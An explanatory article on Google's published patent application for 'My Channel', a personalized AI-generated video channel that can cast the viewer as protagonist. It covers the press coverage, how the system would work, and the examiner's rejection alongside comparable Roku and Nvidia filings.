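# Google's patent application for AI-generated films starring the viewer

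## What Google filed and what was reported

Google filed a US patent application for a personal television channel of AI-generated videos, which it calls "My Channel". Software would make the videos for one viewer, using what Google knows about that person's viewing habits, age group, language and location. In some versions, the viewer would be the lead character, with a face copied from photographs and a voice synthesized from recordings. The application is titled "Creating a Channel of Video Experiences Tailored to a User" and has the publication number US 2026/0370899 A1.

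Google has not announced a product of this kind and does not hold a patent on the idea. In *Google's Insane TV Patent Filing*, a column for the entertainment-industry publication The Ankler, Barmack (2026) saw no sign of a coming launch and reported that a patent examiner had issued a final rejection, to which Google can still respond.

### From filing to headlines

Google filed the application on 13 May 2025, and the US Patent and Trademark Office published it on 19 November 2026. Patentlyze, a news site that tracks technology companies' patents, noticed the application and passed it to the technology news outlet 404 Media, which published *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (Koebler, 2026) on 23 November. The article supplied most of the details that later coverage repeated: a viewer named John who stars in a crime caper and a romantic comedy, a cricket fan who appears in the stands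 of a generated match, and a sample instruction to the AI in which "the user will play the protagonist".

By the next day, Amprazis (2026) had covered the story for the Greek site Techmaniacs in *Η Google θέλει να φτιάχνει σειρές με εσένα πρωταγωνιστή* ("Google wants to make series with you as the lead"). The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, and Supercar Blondie, a site about expensive cars, ran it on 25 November. Vice and The Ankler followed on 1 December.

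Most of the articles rest on the same two early accounts, so their number is a poor guide to how much anyone has established. The coverage was largely a handful of readings of one document. Anifowose (2026), in *Google files patent to clone your face and voice on TV*, lists Patentlyze and the entertainment site Dexerto as sources. Fike (2026), in *Google's Latest AI Idea Is a TV Channel*, takes the sample instruction from 404 Media and the news of the rejection from The Next Web.

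The November date is also less meaningful than it looks, because publication required no decision from Google that month. Section 122(b) of the US patent statute requires the patent office to publish most applications promptly after 18 months from the earliest filing date on which the applicant relies. For an application filed on 13 May 2025, that period ended on Friday 13 November 2026. The office releases new applications on Thursdays, and the next Thursday was the 19th. An applicant can ask for secrecy when filing, but only by certifying that it will not seek protection for the invention in countries that publish applications on a similar schedule. Large companies often want foreign patents, so they often accept publication.

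The application shows what people at Google were thinking about in the spring of 2025. It was not a response to OpenAI's Sora app, which let people put their own likeness into generated clips, because the app did not come out until that September.

### Applications, claims and descriptions

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States it usually lasts until 20 years after the filing date. Google has only applied for that right, and it cannot use a pending or failed application to stop anyone from building a personal AI channel. If the office grants a patent, the owner can sometimes claim a reasonable royalty for use of the invention between publication and grant, but only if whoever used it actually knew of the published application and the application's wording stayed largely unchanged.

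The application has two parts, the claims and the description, which press coverage often conflates. The claims are the numbered sentences at the end that define what the applicant wants to own, and only they set the boundary of the legal right. The description, with its drawings, makes up the rest and has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to build it. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim covered a method in which a server reads a viewing history, generates a video from it and inserts an advertisement. A rival that did only the first two steps and charged a subscription would normally fall outside the claim, because infringing a claim means doing everything in it. Extensive discussion of advertising, voices and cricket in the description would not change that.

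Descriptions are also broad for a practical reason. US law forbids an applicant to add new matter to an application after filing it, so if an examiner objects to a broad claim, the applicant can narrow it only by using something in the original document. Patent lawyers therefore include every variation they can think of as fallbacks, and a feature can appear in a description without anyone having planned to build it. Ion (2026) points out in *Google's bizarre TV patent filing could make you the star* that the use of the viewer's likeness, the most talked-about part of the filing, is one option within a broader system, and that the document also describes possible controls over what personal information the system collects. A version of My Channel that never used the viewer's face would still fit the application's description.

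A patent filing reveals little about a company's plans. In *Google Patented a 24/7 A.I. Video Stream*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, Heer (2026) writes that motives for filing range from committed protection to "employees securing their bonuses". He counts over 300 Google patent documents published in 2026 up to late November, but his search used the company's former name, Google Inc., so the true number may well be higher. A filing can also be defensive. Once an application is public, it counts against anyone who later tries to patent the same thing, so it can benefit the company even if it never leads to a patent or a product.

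Koebler accepts that technology companies regularly file patent applications for things they never build, but thinks this case is different because many AI companies have clearly been trying to build the kind of system Google describes. Koebler cites people who make AI videos for very narrow tastes and trust social media recommendation algorithms to find the audience. Other examples are Meta, which lets advertisers generate many slight variants of an ad and shows each one to the users most likely to react to it, and free streaming channels that run a single old series around the clock. Koebler therefore considers My Channel "barely an evolution" of what exists.

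That seems about half right. The examples do show an industry moving toward ever narrower audiences, but in each of them somebody makes the material first and software then matches it to people, so one video can still serve thousands of viewers. My Channel would pick the viewer before making the video. Each video's cost would then be spread over one viewer, which makes this a different business even if the result on the screen looks much the same.

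### How a prompt becomes a video

The proposal depends on a generative video model, a program that produces video from a written instruction called a prompt. Google's own model is Veo. According to Google's *Create with Flow*, a page about its AI filmmaking tool, Veo makes high-definition video in many visual styles and can render the details of longer prompts. The same page describes Flow TV, a showcase where visitors use an on-screen remote control to flip through channels of AI-made clips and read the prompt behind each one. These channels are not personalized, and Google says that Flow TV collects no data from its visitors.

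Many of these programs are diffusion models. The Daily Upside's *Google Patent Highlights Costs and Benefits of Generative AI Video*, an article on another Google application, describes a diffusion model as one that refines data over multiple iterations. To build one, roughly speaking, engineers add random noise to a very large collection of captioned videos, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognizable remains. They then train a neural network to use the noisy video and its caption to estimate what noise they added.

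To make a new clip, the program runs this in reverse, starting with a short video of pure noise. The network uses the prompt to estimate which part of the video is noise, and the program removes some of it. The program repeats this step, often dozens of times, and rough shapes and movement appear first, then texture. No one draws or films the clip, and the program doesn't build it from a stored one. To keep the result close to the prompt, many systems run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two estimates.

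A video model can use reference images in several ways. The simplest is to fix a photograph as the first frame and have the model continue from it. Another is to convert photographs of a person into a list of numbers that the network takes as input at every step, along with the prompt, so that "a detective walks into a bar" produces a detective with that person's face. A third is to train the model a little further on pictures of the person, which takes more computing for each user.

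Keeping the viewer's face consistent is harder than inserting it, whichever method is used to insert it. A model that handled every frame separately would change the detective's face slightly from one frame to the next. Video models therefore process the frames of a clip together, so that each one constrains the others. Google presents this as an advantage in the application that The Daily Upside covered, where it criticizes other systems for lacking "temporal coherence" and promises longer, higher-quality videos. The problem that matters for My Channel is keeping a given person recognizable from frame to frame, which researchers call identity-preserving video generation.

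Personalizing a channel needs no special model, because the personal details can all go in the prompt. The sample prompt that Koebler quotes is a form with blanks for the user's profile, most-watched titles and preferred genres, with the titles and genres listed in order of preference. Software can fill in the blanks for each user and send the text to the model.

### Where the coverage went astray

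Google had only applied for a patent on the stream, so Heer's headline is wrong to say that Google "patented" it. The mistake is common. Koebler's article opens correctly, saying that Google "filed for a patent", but then calls the document "the patent" throughout. Heer also jokes that the patent office should have rejected the application for being dumb. Anifowose reported the following day that an examiner had rejected it, but on other grounds.

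The publication number of Google's filing ends in A1, which marks the first publication of an application. Granted US patents have numbers ending in B1 or B2. PPC Land's *Google's patent to replace your website with an AI page* describes a granted patent that Google holds in a neighboring field, US 12,536,233 B1, issued on 27 January 2026. It covers a system that could replace an advertiser's landing page with an AI-generated version, built in real time from the user's search history and other signals. That patent shows that Google can win patents on AI content made for a single user, and it may have made the less precise headlines about My Channel easier to believe.

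"Movie" is another loose word. Kelsall (2026), in *Google files patent which means you could become the star*, offers readers the lead in "the next supercar movie or TV show". The passages that reporters quote from the filing use the terms "video experiences" and "customized media content item", which could mean nearly anything. The filing's examples range from an action thriller to a video modeled on the cricket highlights a fan has just watched. Koebler puts "shows" in quotation marks, which seems suitably cautious. A feature-length film for one person would be far harder to generate than a clip of that person cheering in a stadium, and the proposal does not depend on making one.

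Fike's headline describes a channel "where every show stars you", although starring the viewer is only an option. Chowdhury (2026), in *Google wants to turn you into the star*, more carefully puts the viewer in the lead "in one version". Descriptions of the advertisements have also become exaggerated. Koebler writes that the channel would carry customized advertisements, and the Greek coverage describes them as fully personalized. In the sentence Koebler quotes from the filing, however, the video is customized, and a server inserts "at least one advertisement" into it. Google targets advertisements almost everywhere else, so it would probably do so here, but that is an inference from the company's business.

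Google had not responded to 404 Media when the first report appeared, according to Ion, and Fike says it did not respond to Gizmodo or CNET. As of 1 December, Fike still reported no plans to launch My Channel.

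## How the proposed channel would make a film about its viewer

In the basic system, a server gathers information about a viewer, writes it into a prompt and sends the prompt to a video model. It then saves the video and streams it to the viewer's television. Anifowose attributes these steps to Patentlyze, and the other accounts are consistent with them. 凤凰网's *谷歌正在打造一台“AI红果机”，把你的生活拍成24小时播放的爆款剧* ("Google is building an AI machine that turns your life into a round-the-clock hit drama", 2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, includes one of Google's drawings, which shows devices that connect a living room to AI servers. The television would probably do little more than play the video.

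### What goes into the prompt

The server would use the viewer's habits as well as their tastes, age group, language and location. Barmack cites the application's example of a user who watches films for adults on Saturday nights and children's films on Friday nights. A server that relied on a simple list of favorites could easily mix the two and produce something unsuitable for either night. The example also suggests that one "user" may be a family sharing a television.

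Koebler presumes that the viewing history would come from YouTube. Viltovsky (2026), writing for the Russian site Lifehacker in *Google придумала ИИ-канал, который будет снимать боевики с лицом и голосом пользователей* ("Google has invented an AI channel that will shoot action films with users' faces and voices"), points out that Google also has data from Gmail, Maps and Search. But he mentions this as an advantage over other companies, and none of the passages that reporters quote describes the channel using anyone's email.

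The blanks in the sample prompt that Koebler quotes are called user_profile, top_watches and preferred_genres. The profile supplies "characteristics" for the video. The most-watched titles set its "style and format", which according to Viltovsky includes the pace, narrative structure and shape of the picture. The genres set limits on the video. The story is supposed to be customized, so the model would imitate the look and pace of the viewer's favorites without retelling their plots.

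Suppose that John is in his thirties, speaks English and lives in Leeds. His most-watched titles are a heist series, a police comedy and a baking contest, and his favorite genres are crime, comedy and romance, in that order. The server fills in the blanks with these details. The video model then receives a paragraph of instructions, in more or less ordinary English, to create a new story with John as the protagonist, told in the quick, jokey manner of the heist series. These details are invented, but the application also has a viewer named John, and one of the titles it offers him is "a crime/comedy caper", which is about what this list would produce.

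The prompt ranks titles and genres but doesn't include how much of each the viewer watched. Someone who watched 90 hours of crime drama and two hours of romance last year would get the same list as someone who watched 50 hours of crime drama and 49 of romance. The quoted passage also doesn't specify what makes a title a top watch. Google could rank titles by hours watched or number of viewings, or count only the titles that the viewer finished. The choice matters because, in a house with a baby, a three-minute lullaby might rank first by viewings but very low by hours.

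It is less clear how many models the channel would use. Koebler describes the sample as a prompt for a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text, but it opens by addressing a "customized video generating model". In Viltovsky's description, a language model analyzes the viewer's most-watched videos and series. These details would fit a common arrangement in which a language model expands a short request into a script or shot list, which a video model then renders. Some such step seems necessary, because a request for a fun romantic comedy starring John leaves nearly everything undecided.

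### The channel on the screen

My Channel would appear as a separate channel on the television's home screen, Viltovsky reports, and opening it would bring up a selection of shows. In the application's example, the screen is labeled "John's Channel" and offers John four titles: the crime comedy, a romantic comedy, a science-fiction adventure and an action thriller. A single prompt with a single ranking of genres would tend to produce four similar videos, so the server presumably varies the prompt for each title.

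The screen looks more like a menu than a broadcast, although Koebler's headline refers to a "24/7 AI TV Channel" and Barmack describes a continuous stream. Filling a channel around the clock takes 168 hours of video a week, and four new ten-minute videos come to only 40 minutes. Google could generate far more than four, or show them repeatedly. But Google may also mean "channel" in the YouTube sense, a page of videos from which people pick what they want, which fits the drawing of John's Channel better.

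Viltovsky writes that the system would generate episodes both on request and automatically, and Anifowose reports that the automatic ones could come weekly, monthly or yearly. A viewer who requests a video has to wait for it, but the server could take account of what that person feels like watching that evening. Scheduled videos can be made overnight and be ready when the viewer turns on the television, but the server has to rely on a profile that may be weeks old, and it will use computing time on videos that nobody opens. A yearly video sounds less like television than like a birthday greeting or the summaries of the year's listening that music services send to their users.

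### Adding the advertisements

Once the video exists, it can go to an advertising server, where a component called the advertising stitcher inserts one or more advertisements. Google calls the result "an updated customized media content item". Viltovsky writes that the system *may* send the video to this server, which would allow a version without advertising.

Ad stitching is common in streaming. A streaming service normally cuts a video into segments a few seconds long and sends the player a list of them to fetch in order. The stitcher adds the advertisement's segments to that list, and the television plays everything as one continuous stream. If the television's app instead interrupted the program and fetched the advertisement separately, ad-blocking software could detect it more easily. Stitching also lets Google choose the advertisement long after it makes the video. A comedy generated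 on Monday could carry one advertisement when John watches it on Friday and a different one when he watches it again in March.

WinFuture's *Google plant individuelle KI-Serien mit Nutzern in Hauptrollen* (2026), a report on a German technology site ("Google plans individual AI series with users in leading roles"), suggests that the advertising could go further and become a direct part of the entertainment made for the viewer. If that means a commercial break within the stream, a stitcher does this. If it means product placement, with John's detective drinking a sponsor's lemonade, the server would have to include the sponsor earlier, when it writes the prompt. The sentence that Koebler quotes covers only the insertion of an advertisement into an existing video.

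### The viewer's face and voice

The steps described so far could work without a picture of the viewer. The sample prompt makes the user the protagonist, but text alone can give that character only John's name, his age and perhaps his city. The system also needs images to give the character John's face.

In the versions that use the viewer's likeness, the system would use photos or videos to make an avatar, a digital double that it can place in different stories. Videos are more useful than photos because they show the face from the side and how it changes when the person talks or laughs. With only one photo taken from the front, the model has to fill in the rest, and John would probably notice mistakes that strangers might miss.

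The avatar also needs a voice. Programs that imitate voices typically convert a recording of a person into numbers that describe how the person sounds, then use those numbers to speak any text. My Channel could take its recordings from an unusual source, the television's voice assistant. Barmack reports that the system would store what people tell the assistant, whether through the remote control, a phone or a smart speaker, "for use in generating customized media content". He takes this to mean that spoken commands would be used to create the synthetic voice. The quoted words could also mean only that the server stores a request for westerns and makes a western. But Ion reads the application as Barmack does, and writes that stored voice data could supply the avatar's dialogue, so the application very likely includes the synthetic voice.

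A hundred voice commands of two seconds each add up to more than three minutes of speech, which is enough for many voice-imitation programs. But nearly all of it would be in the flat tone people use to ask for the next episode. The program would have to infer how John sounds when he is frightened or in love, and thrillers and romantic comedies depend on those emotions. A television's microphone also records whoever is holding the remote, so the server would need to tell the members of a household apart before it built a voice for any of them. Otherwise, the film might give John his daughter's voice.

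According to Ion, the application describes possible controls over both the collection and the use of personal information, though apparently only in general terms. Many of Google's patent applications contain a stock paragraph of this kind. If this is the same one, it reveals little about the settings a viewer would find on the television. Ion sensibly points out that speaking a command into a remote is a separate decision from agreeing to have one's voice recreated for a fictional character. None of the reports describes a separate step for giving that agreement, and whether the law would require one is a separate question.

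Because the server describes the viewer in a paragraph of text, Google could show people that paragraph and let them correct it, though the reports don't mention this option. John, for example, could delete the baking contest. Google's Flow TV already offers something similar by letting visitors read the prompt behind each clip. However, people might not enjoy reading the server's description of them.

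### The cricket fan

The application's most complete example of how these parts would work together involves cricket. It begins when someone watches highlights featuring a cricketer whom Google calls "Player 1". This viewing is added to the person's history, which the server can then use as a basis for making a cricket video.

The server then adds news to the prompt. In one of the drawings that 凤凰网 reproduces, the news is the Cricket World Cup and Player 1's recent performance. A video model learns from material collected before a certain date, so any later events that should appear in the video have to be included in the prompt.

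The prompt calls for a video that is similar to the highlights and includes these events. It then suggests a part for the viewer, who might be "cheering for India in the stands" or might meet Player 1 in person. The suggestion starts with "perhaps", so the same prompt could put the fan in the crowd in one video and on the pitch in another.

If the film shows the fan in the stands, only the fan's face has to be right. The other spectators can be anybody, and Player 1 can be a small figure in the distance. A conversation between the fan and Player 1 requires two recognizable people in the same shot. It also requires a likeness of Player 1, who has presumably not uploaded photographs for the system to use, and this raises a separate legal question about permission. When the video is ready, the server can send it through the ad stitcher to the screen like any other video.

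The quoted prompt doesn't show how the server determined that this person supports India. It may have inferred this from the viewer's location or language, or from the player's team. Any of these could lead to a wrong inference, since many people admire a batsman who plays for the other side. When a recommendation system makes this kind of mistake, the viewer can scroll past an unwanted thumbnail, but My Channel could show a fan from Lahore a film of himself weeping with joy at an Indian victory.

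Unlike ordinary highlights, the video would also mix fact and fiction. Player 1's form and the tournament would be real, but the model would invent the strokes on the screen, because the prompt mentions a century without describing how the runs were scored. Viltovsky likewise writes that the system would generate a fictional story about a World Cup, although in his version the sport is football. Of the reports, only Anifowose's gives the example of a *Game of Thrones* fan who finds himself in King's Landing. The cricket prompt is the more reliable example because Koebler quotes its text.

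### Recommending and generating

YouTube already uses what it knows about people to decide what to show them. On its *Recommendations* page, the company says the system's core job is to help people find videos they want to watch, and that it considers viewing behavior, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and satisfaction surveys, among other things. Roughly, a recommendation system estimates how much a viewer would value each video in a large existing set, then puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the screen. My Channel would use some of the same information but, as WinFuture explains, it would create new entertainment for each viewer instead of selecting suitable videos.

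A recommender can only offer videos that already exist. If nobody has made a Tamil-language heist comedy about cricket, the viewer gets the nearest match. YouTube's custom feed, which people steer with a written prompt, looks a little like My Channel, but it shows videos that somebody has already uploaded. According to Google's help page *Create & manage your custom feed on YouTube Home*, watching one of them counts toward its creator's viewing time and earnings as usual. A video that My Channel generated for John would have no such creator to pay.

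Another Google patent application, by Murugesan, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), uses personal data to recommend television rather than generate it. The proposed app records how someone uses its menus, stores that information on the device, and builds a model of the viewer there to choose recommendations. Detailed personalization therefore doesn't always require a profile on a distant server. My Channel would have a harder time working this way, because the large video models it depends on run in data centers, and at least the finished prompt would have to be sent to one.

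In *¿Y si el algoritmo dejase de recomendarte películas y comenzase a fabricártelas?* ("What if the algorithm stopped recommending films to you and started making them?"), a piece for a newsletter on AI and film, Neira (2026) argues that personalization would shape the work itself instead of the catalogue. This seems right, but the system would lose the evidence a recommender has about how other people reacted to a video. If thousands of viewers with tastes like John's gave up on a film after ten minutes, a recommender can avoid suggesting it to him. When the server makes a new video for John alone, it can check whether the video matches his favorite genres, but it has no viewer reactions to draw on.

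WinFuture expects the output to be rather bland, and the prompt gives some reason to agree, since it is an ordered list of things the viewer already likes, with an instruction to stick to them. Recommenders also tend to repeat themselves, but their catalogues are full of other people's ideas, and occasionally one is something the viewer would never have asked for.

Koebler and WinFuture both worry that personal channels would leave people with fewer shows in common to talk about. As an example of shared viewing, 凤凰网 cites infochammel, a deliberately absurd virtual television station that has been running on YouTube for more than a decade. Its audience may be only a few strangers in the middle of the night, but they all see the same thing. Recommendation feeds have already made shared viewing less common, though two people with different feeds can still come across the same video or send each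 other a link. John could send his friends the crime caper too, but it would be a film about John, made for John, and would probably interest them less than it interests him.

### Whether the channel would learn to hold attention

Barmack's list of what the application contains includes, in his own words, adjusting what people see based on their behavior. After the list, he asks readers to imagine the most alarming version of My Channel, which would keep someone in a loop of personalized videos and produce variations until it found "the precise combination that makes you stay". In its own discussion of where the idea might lead, 凤凰网 likewise writes that every viewing could inform the next video.

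If the server counts My Channel's own videos as part of the viewing history, the design creates a mild feedback loop. John watches the crime caper because it is the first title on the screen. Crime then moves up in his ranking, and next week's selection has more of it. His channel could grow narrower in this way without anyone at Google intending to keep him watching.

Barmack's loop would also require the system to measure when John stops watching, produce deliberately different versions, and keep whichever one he watched longer. The sample prompt includes none of these steps. It has blanks for what John likes but none for how long he watched, and none of the reports quotes a passage in which Google describes testing variants on a viewer.

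Such testing would also be slow if it relied on one person. Suppose John finishes 60 percent of videos with one type of ending and 70 percent of videos with another. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take about 350 viewings of each type, or nearly eight months at three videos a night. Google could get an answer much faster by pooling results from many viewers, and it has long experience of running experiments on that scale. So the loop is feasible, and a company that sells advertising would have an obvious motive to build it. But judging by the coverage, the loop is Barmack's extrapolation and is not in Google's application.

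### GPS, social media and feature films

According to *Google bi ustvarjal filme, v katerih bi igrali glavno vlogo mi* ("Google would make films in which we played the lead"), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, the server would use IP addresses, GPS positions and social network activity, and would connect to other streaming services to learn more about the viewer's taste. It would use this data to generate feature-length films and shorter clips in real time. The article is a single paragraph and doesn't name its source. Koebler, Barmack, Ion and Anifowose mention none of these details.

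The use of IP addresses and GPS is plausible, because several reports agree that the system would use the viewer's location, and these are the two most obvious ways to find it. GPS is much more precise, since it can locate a house where an IP address often gives only a city. Social media would be a natural source for the current events in the cricket prompt, but that is only a guess about where the server would get them. The connection to other streaming services has no support elsewhere. If true, it would be important because a YouTube history leaves out everything a person watches on Netflix.

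The claim about generating feature films in real time is the hardest to reconcile with the other reports. Generating video in real time means producing each minute of it in a minute or less, so that the viewer can watch while the rest is still being made. The system that Anifowose describes saves its videos before streaming them and makes some of them on a weekly or monthly schedule, which would be unnecessary if it could generate a whole film as the viewer watched. Still, Google could have included both methods as alternatives. Monitor's details are specific enough that they may come from the application's description, where long lists of options are normal, but one unsourced paragraph is weak evidence that Google wants to generate full-length films while people watch.

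## The patent examiner's rejection and similar filings by other companies

GPS tracking, cloned voices and invented cricket matches matter to a patent examiner mainly if they appear in the claims. An application usually has a few independent claims, which stand on their own and are the broadest, and a longer list of dependent claims, each of which adds a detail to an earlier claim. For example, an independent claim might cover a server that makes a customized video, and a dependent claim might cover the same server when the video includes the viewer's face.

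The press reports don't quote Google's claims, but the examiner's objection gives a fair idea of them. According to Barmack, the examiner found that the claims only combined things older patents already covered: video customized by AI, recommendations based on a person's tastes, and the insertion of advertisements. An examiner has to account for every element of a claim, so Google's independent claims probably cover something like a process in which software uses data about a viewer to decide what video to make, a generative model makes it, a server inserts at least one advertisement, and the viewer's device plays the result.

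Google probably described casting the viewer as the protagonist but left it out of the independent claims. If those claims required the viewer's face, the examiner would have needed an earlier document that showed a customer's face in a generated video, and Barmack's list has no separate entry for one. That isn't conclusive, because a patent on AI-customized video could easily include the customer's face. But Ion noted that the viewer's likeness is optional in the application, and applicants seldom put optional features in their broadest claim. A dependent claim on the avatar is quite possible, since it would be easy to add and would give Google something to fall back on.

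### What the examiner decided

The examiner's letters explaining the rejection, known as office actions, have been public since 19 November. Once the US patent office publishes an application, anyone can read the correspondence between the examiner and the applicant in Patent Center, the office's online database. An article by Chowdhury on 25 November left the impression that the reasons were secret. Chowdhury cited Patentlyze for the news of the rejection and added that the reasons "were not publicly established in the report", which was a fair description of Patentlyze's report. Barmack summarised the latest office action on 1 December, but he doesn't name the earlier patents or date the letters.

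A final rejection ends a round of patent examination, but the applicant can pay to open another. The examiner first searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents, papers and products, and sends an office action with any objections. The applicant answers with arguments, amended claims or both. If the examiner still objects, the next office action is normally final and limits what the applicant can change without opening a new round. Google has therefore very likely answered the examiner once already, before the public knew that the application existed.

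Another Google application is in a similar position. According to Prosecution Insights' *Method and Apparatus for a Virtual Online Video Channel* (2026), a page on a site that tracks US patent examination, Google filed it in July 2024 and had received a final rejection by April 2026, partly for obviousness. The examiner in that case has granted 678 of the 943 applications he has resolved, or 72 percent. That rate includes applications that never reached a final rejection, so it overstates the chances of one that has. Still, he could hardly have granted so many if applicants usually gave up after the first refusal.

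### Why a combination can be obvious

To be patentable, an invention has to be new and more than an obvious step from what came before. Novelty is the easier test to pass, because an examiner can show that a claim isn't new only by finding a single earlier document that contains every element of it. To show that a claim is obvious, the examiner can combine elements from different documents if there is a good reason to put them together.

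Under Section 103 of the patent statute, the examiner asks whether the claimed invention as a whole would have been obvious, just before the filing date, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. This hypothetical person is a competent engineer who knows all the relevant earlier work but isn't especially inventive. For My Channel, that means someone who builds streaming services and understands generative video in May 2025. OpenAI's Sora app can't count against Google because it came out four months later.

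In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court laid out how to decide whether an invention is obvious. The examiner establishes what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it and how skilled an ordinary engineer in the field would be. The applicant can also offer outside evidence, such as other companies' failed attempts to solve the same problem. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the court added that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious when each element does what it did before and the result is predictable.

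If the examiner began with a patent on a server that generates video from a user's profile, it would lack two things that Google's claim probably includes, the viewing history and the advertisement. A recommendation patent would supply the first, and an ad-insertion patent the second. The examiner would then have to explain why an engineer would combine all three. Streaming services already use viewing history to predict what people like, so anyone trying to make a better custom video would want it. An engineer would have a reason to add advertisements because they pay for free television, and a stitcher can insert a commercial into a generated video just as it can into a filmed one.

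On this reconstruction, the rejection looks fairly strong because each part of My Channel would do the same job as before and would hardly affect the others. Google would have a better case if the parts affected one another more. For instance, if the model wrote each story around its commercial break, so that the detective opened the wrong door just before the advertisement, Google could argue that it had done more than add a stitcher to the end of a video generator.

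The idea of a personal channel is also much older than generative video. Google's own patent *Generating a stream of content for a channel* (Datar, Kosslyn and colleagues, 2015) describes software that picks a channel category for a user, based partly on that user's activity, and then scores new items for it. Amazon's patent *Customization of media play* (Bakare and Gill, 2014) describes internet television channels that users define for themselves. Neither patent involves making new videos, and there is no sign that the My Channel examiner cited either. But they would make it difficult for Google to present the channel itself as the inventive part.

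### Roku's version of the problem

The final rejection of a patent application from Roku, which makes streaming devices and television software, shows how an examiner builds this kind of argument. Roku filed the application in June 2024, and Prosecution Insights' *Video-Content System with Narrative-Based Video Content Generation Feature* (2026) reproduces the rejection, dated 6 March 2026.

Roku's main claim covers a chain of AI models. A "narration model" takes a short text that gives a story's plot, setting or characters and expands it into a more detailed narrative. Software then selects parts of the narrative that meet a condition, such as containing a person's name, a place or an animal. An image model makes pictures from those parts, an animation model turns the pictures into video segments, and the software joins the segments.

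The examiner, Yanna Wu, rejected Google's application by combining three earlier patent applications. Wu started with Chen, which describes an avatar that acts out a text message with animations from a database. Chen doesn't explain where the database gets its images, so Wu added Watanabe, in which a program generates images from keywords. Because Chen's user supplies the text, Wu also added Reale, in which a system develops a user's input into a fuller story.

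Wu's stated reason for adding Watanabe, that "the combination makes the method comprehensive without missing steps", is rather weak. Any set of parts will make a method complete if somebody picks them by looking at the finished claim, and courts have long warned examiners against this kind of hindsight. The reason for adding Reale, that users could then create more detailed stories and videos, is better because an engineer might have wanted that without seeing Roku's application. If the My Channel examiner relied on reasoning like Wu's for Watanabe, Google has grounds to contest the rejection.

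One of Roku's dependent claims is closer to My Channel because it adds data from a user profile to the input. Wu rejected it, relying partly on Davis, an application published in 2013 about an avatar that imitates a particular person's personality and behavior. Wu reasoned that a profile would let the system consider users' preferences. Another examiner could disagree, but Google can't expect much credit for the idea alone of feeding a profile into a video generator.

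Roku's main claim is about how to turn a story into pictures. It doesn't require a viewing history, an advertisement or anyone's likeness, so it would apply equally to a bedtime story that a parent typed in. Google's claims seem to concern the service around the model, including whose tastes shape the video and how advertising is added. In principle, both companies could obtain patents, and a personal channel could infringe both.

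The Roku case also shows why it can be hard to overcome a rejection by amending the claims. Wu first rejected the claims on 18 November 2025. Roku's representatives spoke to Wu by telephone on 19 February and filed amended claims the same day. Wu accepted that the amendment overcame the documents cited in the first rejection, but searched again and 15 days later issued the final rejection, based on a new combination of documents.

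According to Prosecution Insights, Wu grants 81 percent of applications overall and 99 percent of those in which the applicant has an interview. Much of that gap is probably due to which applicants ask for interviews, since lawyers are more likely to request one when agreement seems near. Roku received a final rejection despite having an interview.

Roku's application was still under final rejection in April 2026. Roku had until 6 September at the latest to reply, so by now it has either taken the case further or lost the application.

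### The March deadline and Google's choices

Barmack reports that Google has until March 2027 to amend or appeal. According to the office action sent to Roku, an applicant usually has three months from the date of a final rejection to reply and can pay for more time, up to six months in total. News of Google's rejection was out by 25 November, so a three-month period would have ended by 25 February. The March deadline must therefore be the six-month limit, which means the examiner sent the rejection in September 2026, about 16 months after Google filed.

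If the date was 15 September, for example, Google could reply without an extension fee until 15 December. After that, it would have to pay for each extra month, up to 15 March. Under the fees that took effect in January 2025, a large company pays about $1,600 for all three extra months, which is too little to influence Google's decision.

If an applicant replies within two months but the examiner's response, called an advisory action, comes after the three months run out, the office counts extension fees from the date of the advisory action. This way, the applicant doesn't pay for the examiner's delay. In the example, if Google replied on 10 November and got an answer on 5 January, it would save three weeks of extension time. The six-month limit would stay the same.

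If Google replies with new arguments and the examiner remains unconvinced, the application still lapses at six months unless Google has taken another formal step. Fike mentions two such steps, revising the claims and appealing.

Google can revise the claims straight away, but after a final rejection the examiner can refuse to consider an amendment that would require a new search. Examiners usually accept minor corrections and the deletion of claims. To make a substantial change, Google would normally file a request for continued examination and pay a fee for another round with the same examiner. The examiner would then have to consider the new claims, but Roku's experience suggests that even if an amendment avoids the old documents, the examiner may find new ones.

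An appeal would make more sense if Google thought the examiner was wrong. A panel of administrative judges at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board would review the rejection. The board judges the claims as they stand, so Google wouldn't have to narrow them, but a decision often takes more than a year. If Google lost there, it could go to a federal appeals court. Google could also file a continuation, a new application with the same description, which would keep the May 2025 filing date and let it try different claims. Or it could let the application lapse.

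Any narrower claim must be based on what the original application already contains. Google could limit a claim to prompts that rank the viewer's titles and genres, like the sample Koebler quotes. But a skilled engineer might well have thought of ranking a list, and a rival could avoid the claim by leaving the list unranked.

Adding the viewer's face to the claims might not help Google much, because Zao, a Chinese phone app, was already putting users' faces into film scenes in 2019. A claim on likenesses can succeed if it has some further feature. In March 2026, the patent office granted US 12,574,610, on a system that generates adult videos with a real person's digital likeness, within limits that this person sets. Google's application reportedly mentions controls over personal information, but such a general statement would give its lawyers little basis for a narrower claim.

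The most distinctive detail in the coverage is probably that the system would build a character's voice from commands spoken to a television's assistant. An examiner might find it harder to arrive at that method by combining old patents. But a patent limited to it would be narrow, since a competitor could avoid it by asking viewers to read a few sentences into their phones.

### Nvidia's patent

The AI chipmaker Nvidia already has a patent on a system quite similar to My Channel. The patent office published its application, US 2025/0380034, on 11 December 2025 and granted it on 5 May 2026 as US 12,621,539. The abstract describes a generator that turns data from a user's profile and one or more "video content objectives" directed at that user into prompts for a video model, then streams the result to the user's equipment, possibly in real time.

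The main difference is in the objectives. An objective aimed at a viewer could be to sell the viewer a car or explain a new phone plan, and the generated video would then be the advertisement or announcement itself. Google would instead generate entertainment and insert the advertisement later. Nvidia's wording is broad enough to include entertainment too, and the abstract doesn't require a separate commercial, a channel with the viewer's name on it or the viewer's face. But an abstract doesn't define the legal right, and Nvidia's granted claims could well be narrower, particularly if it had to amend them to satisfy its own examiner.

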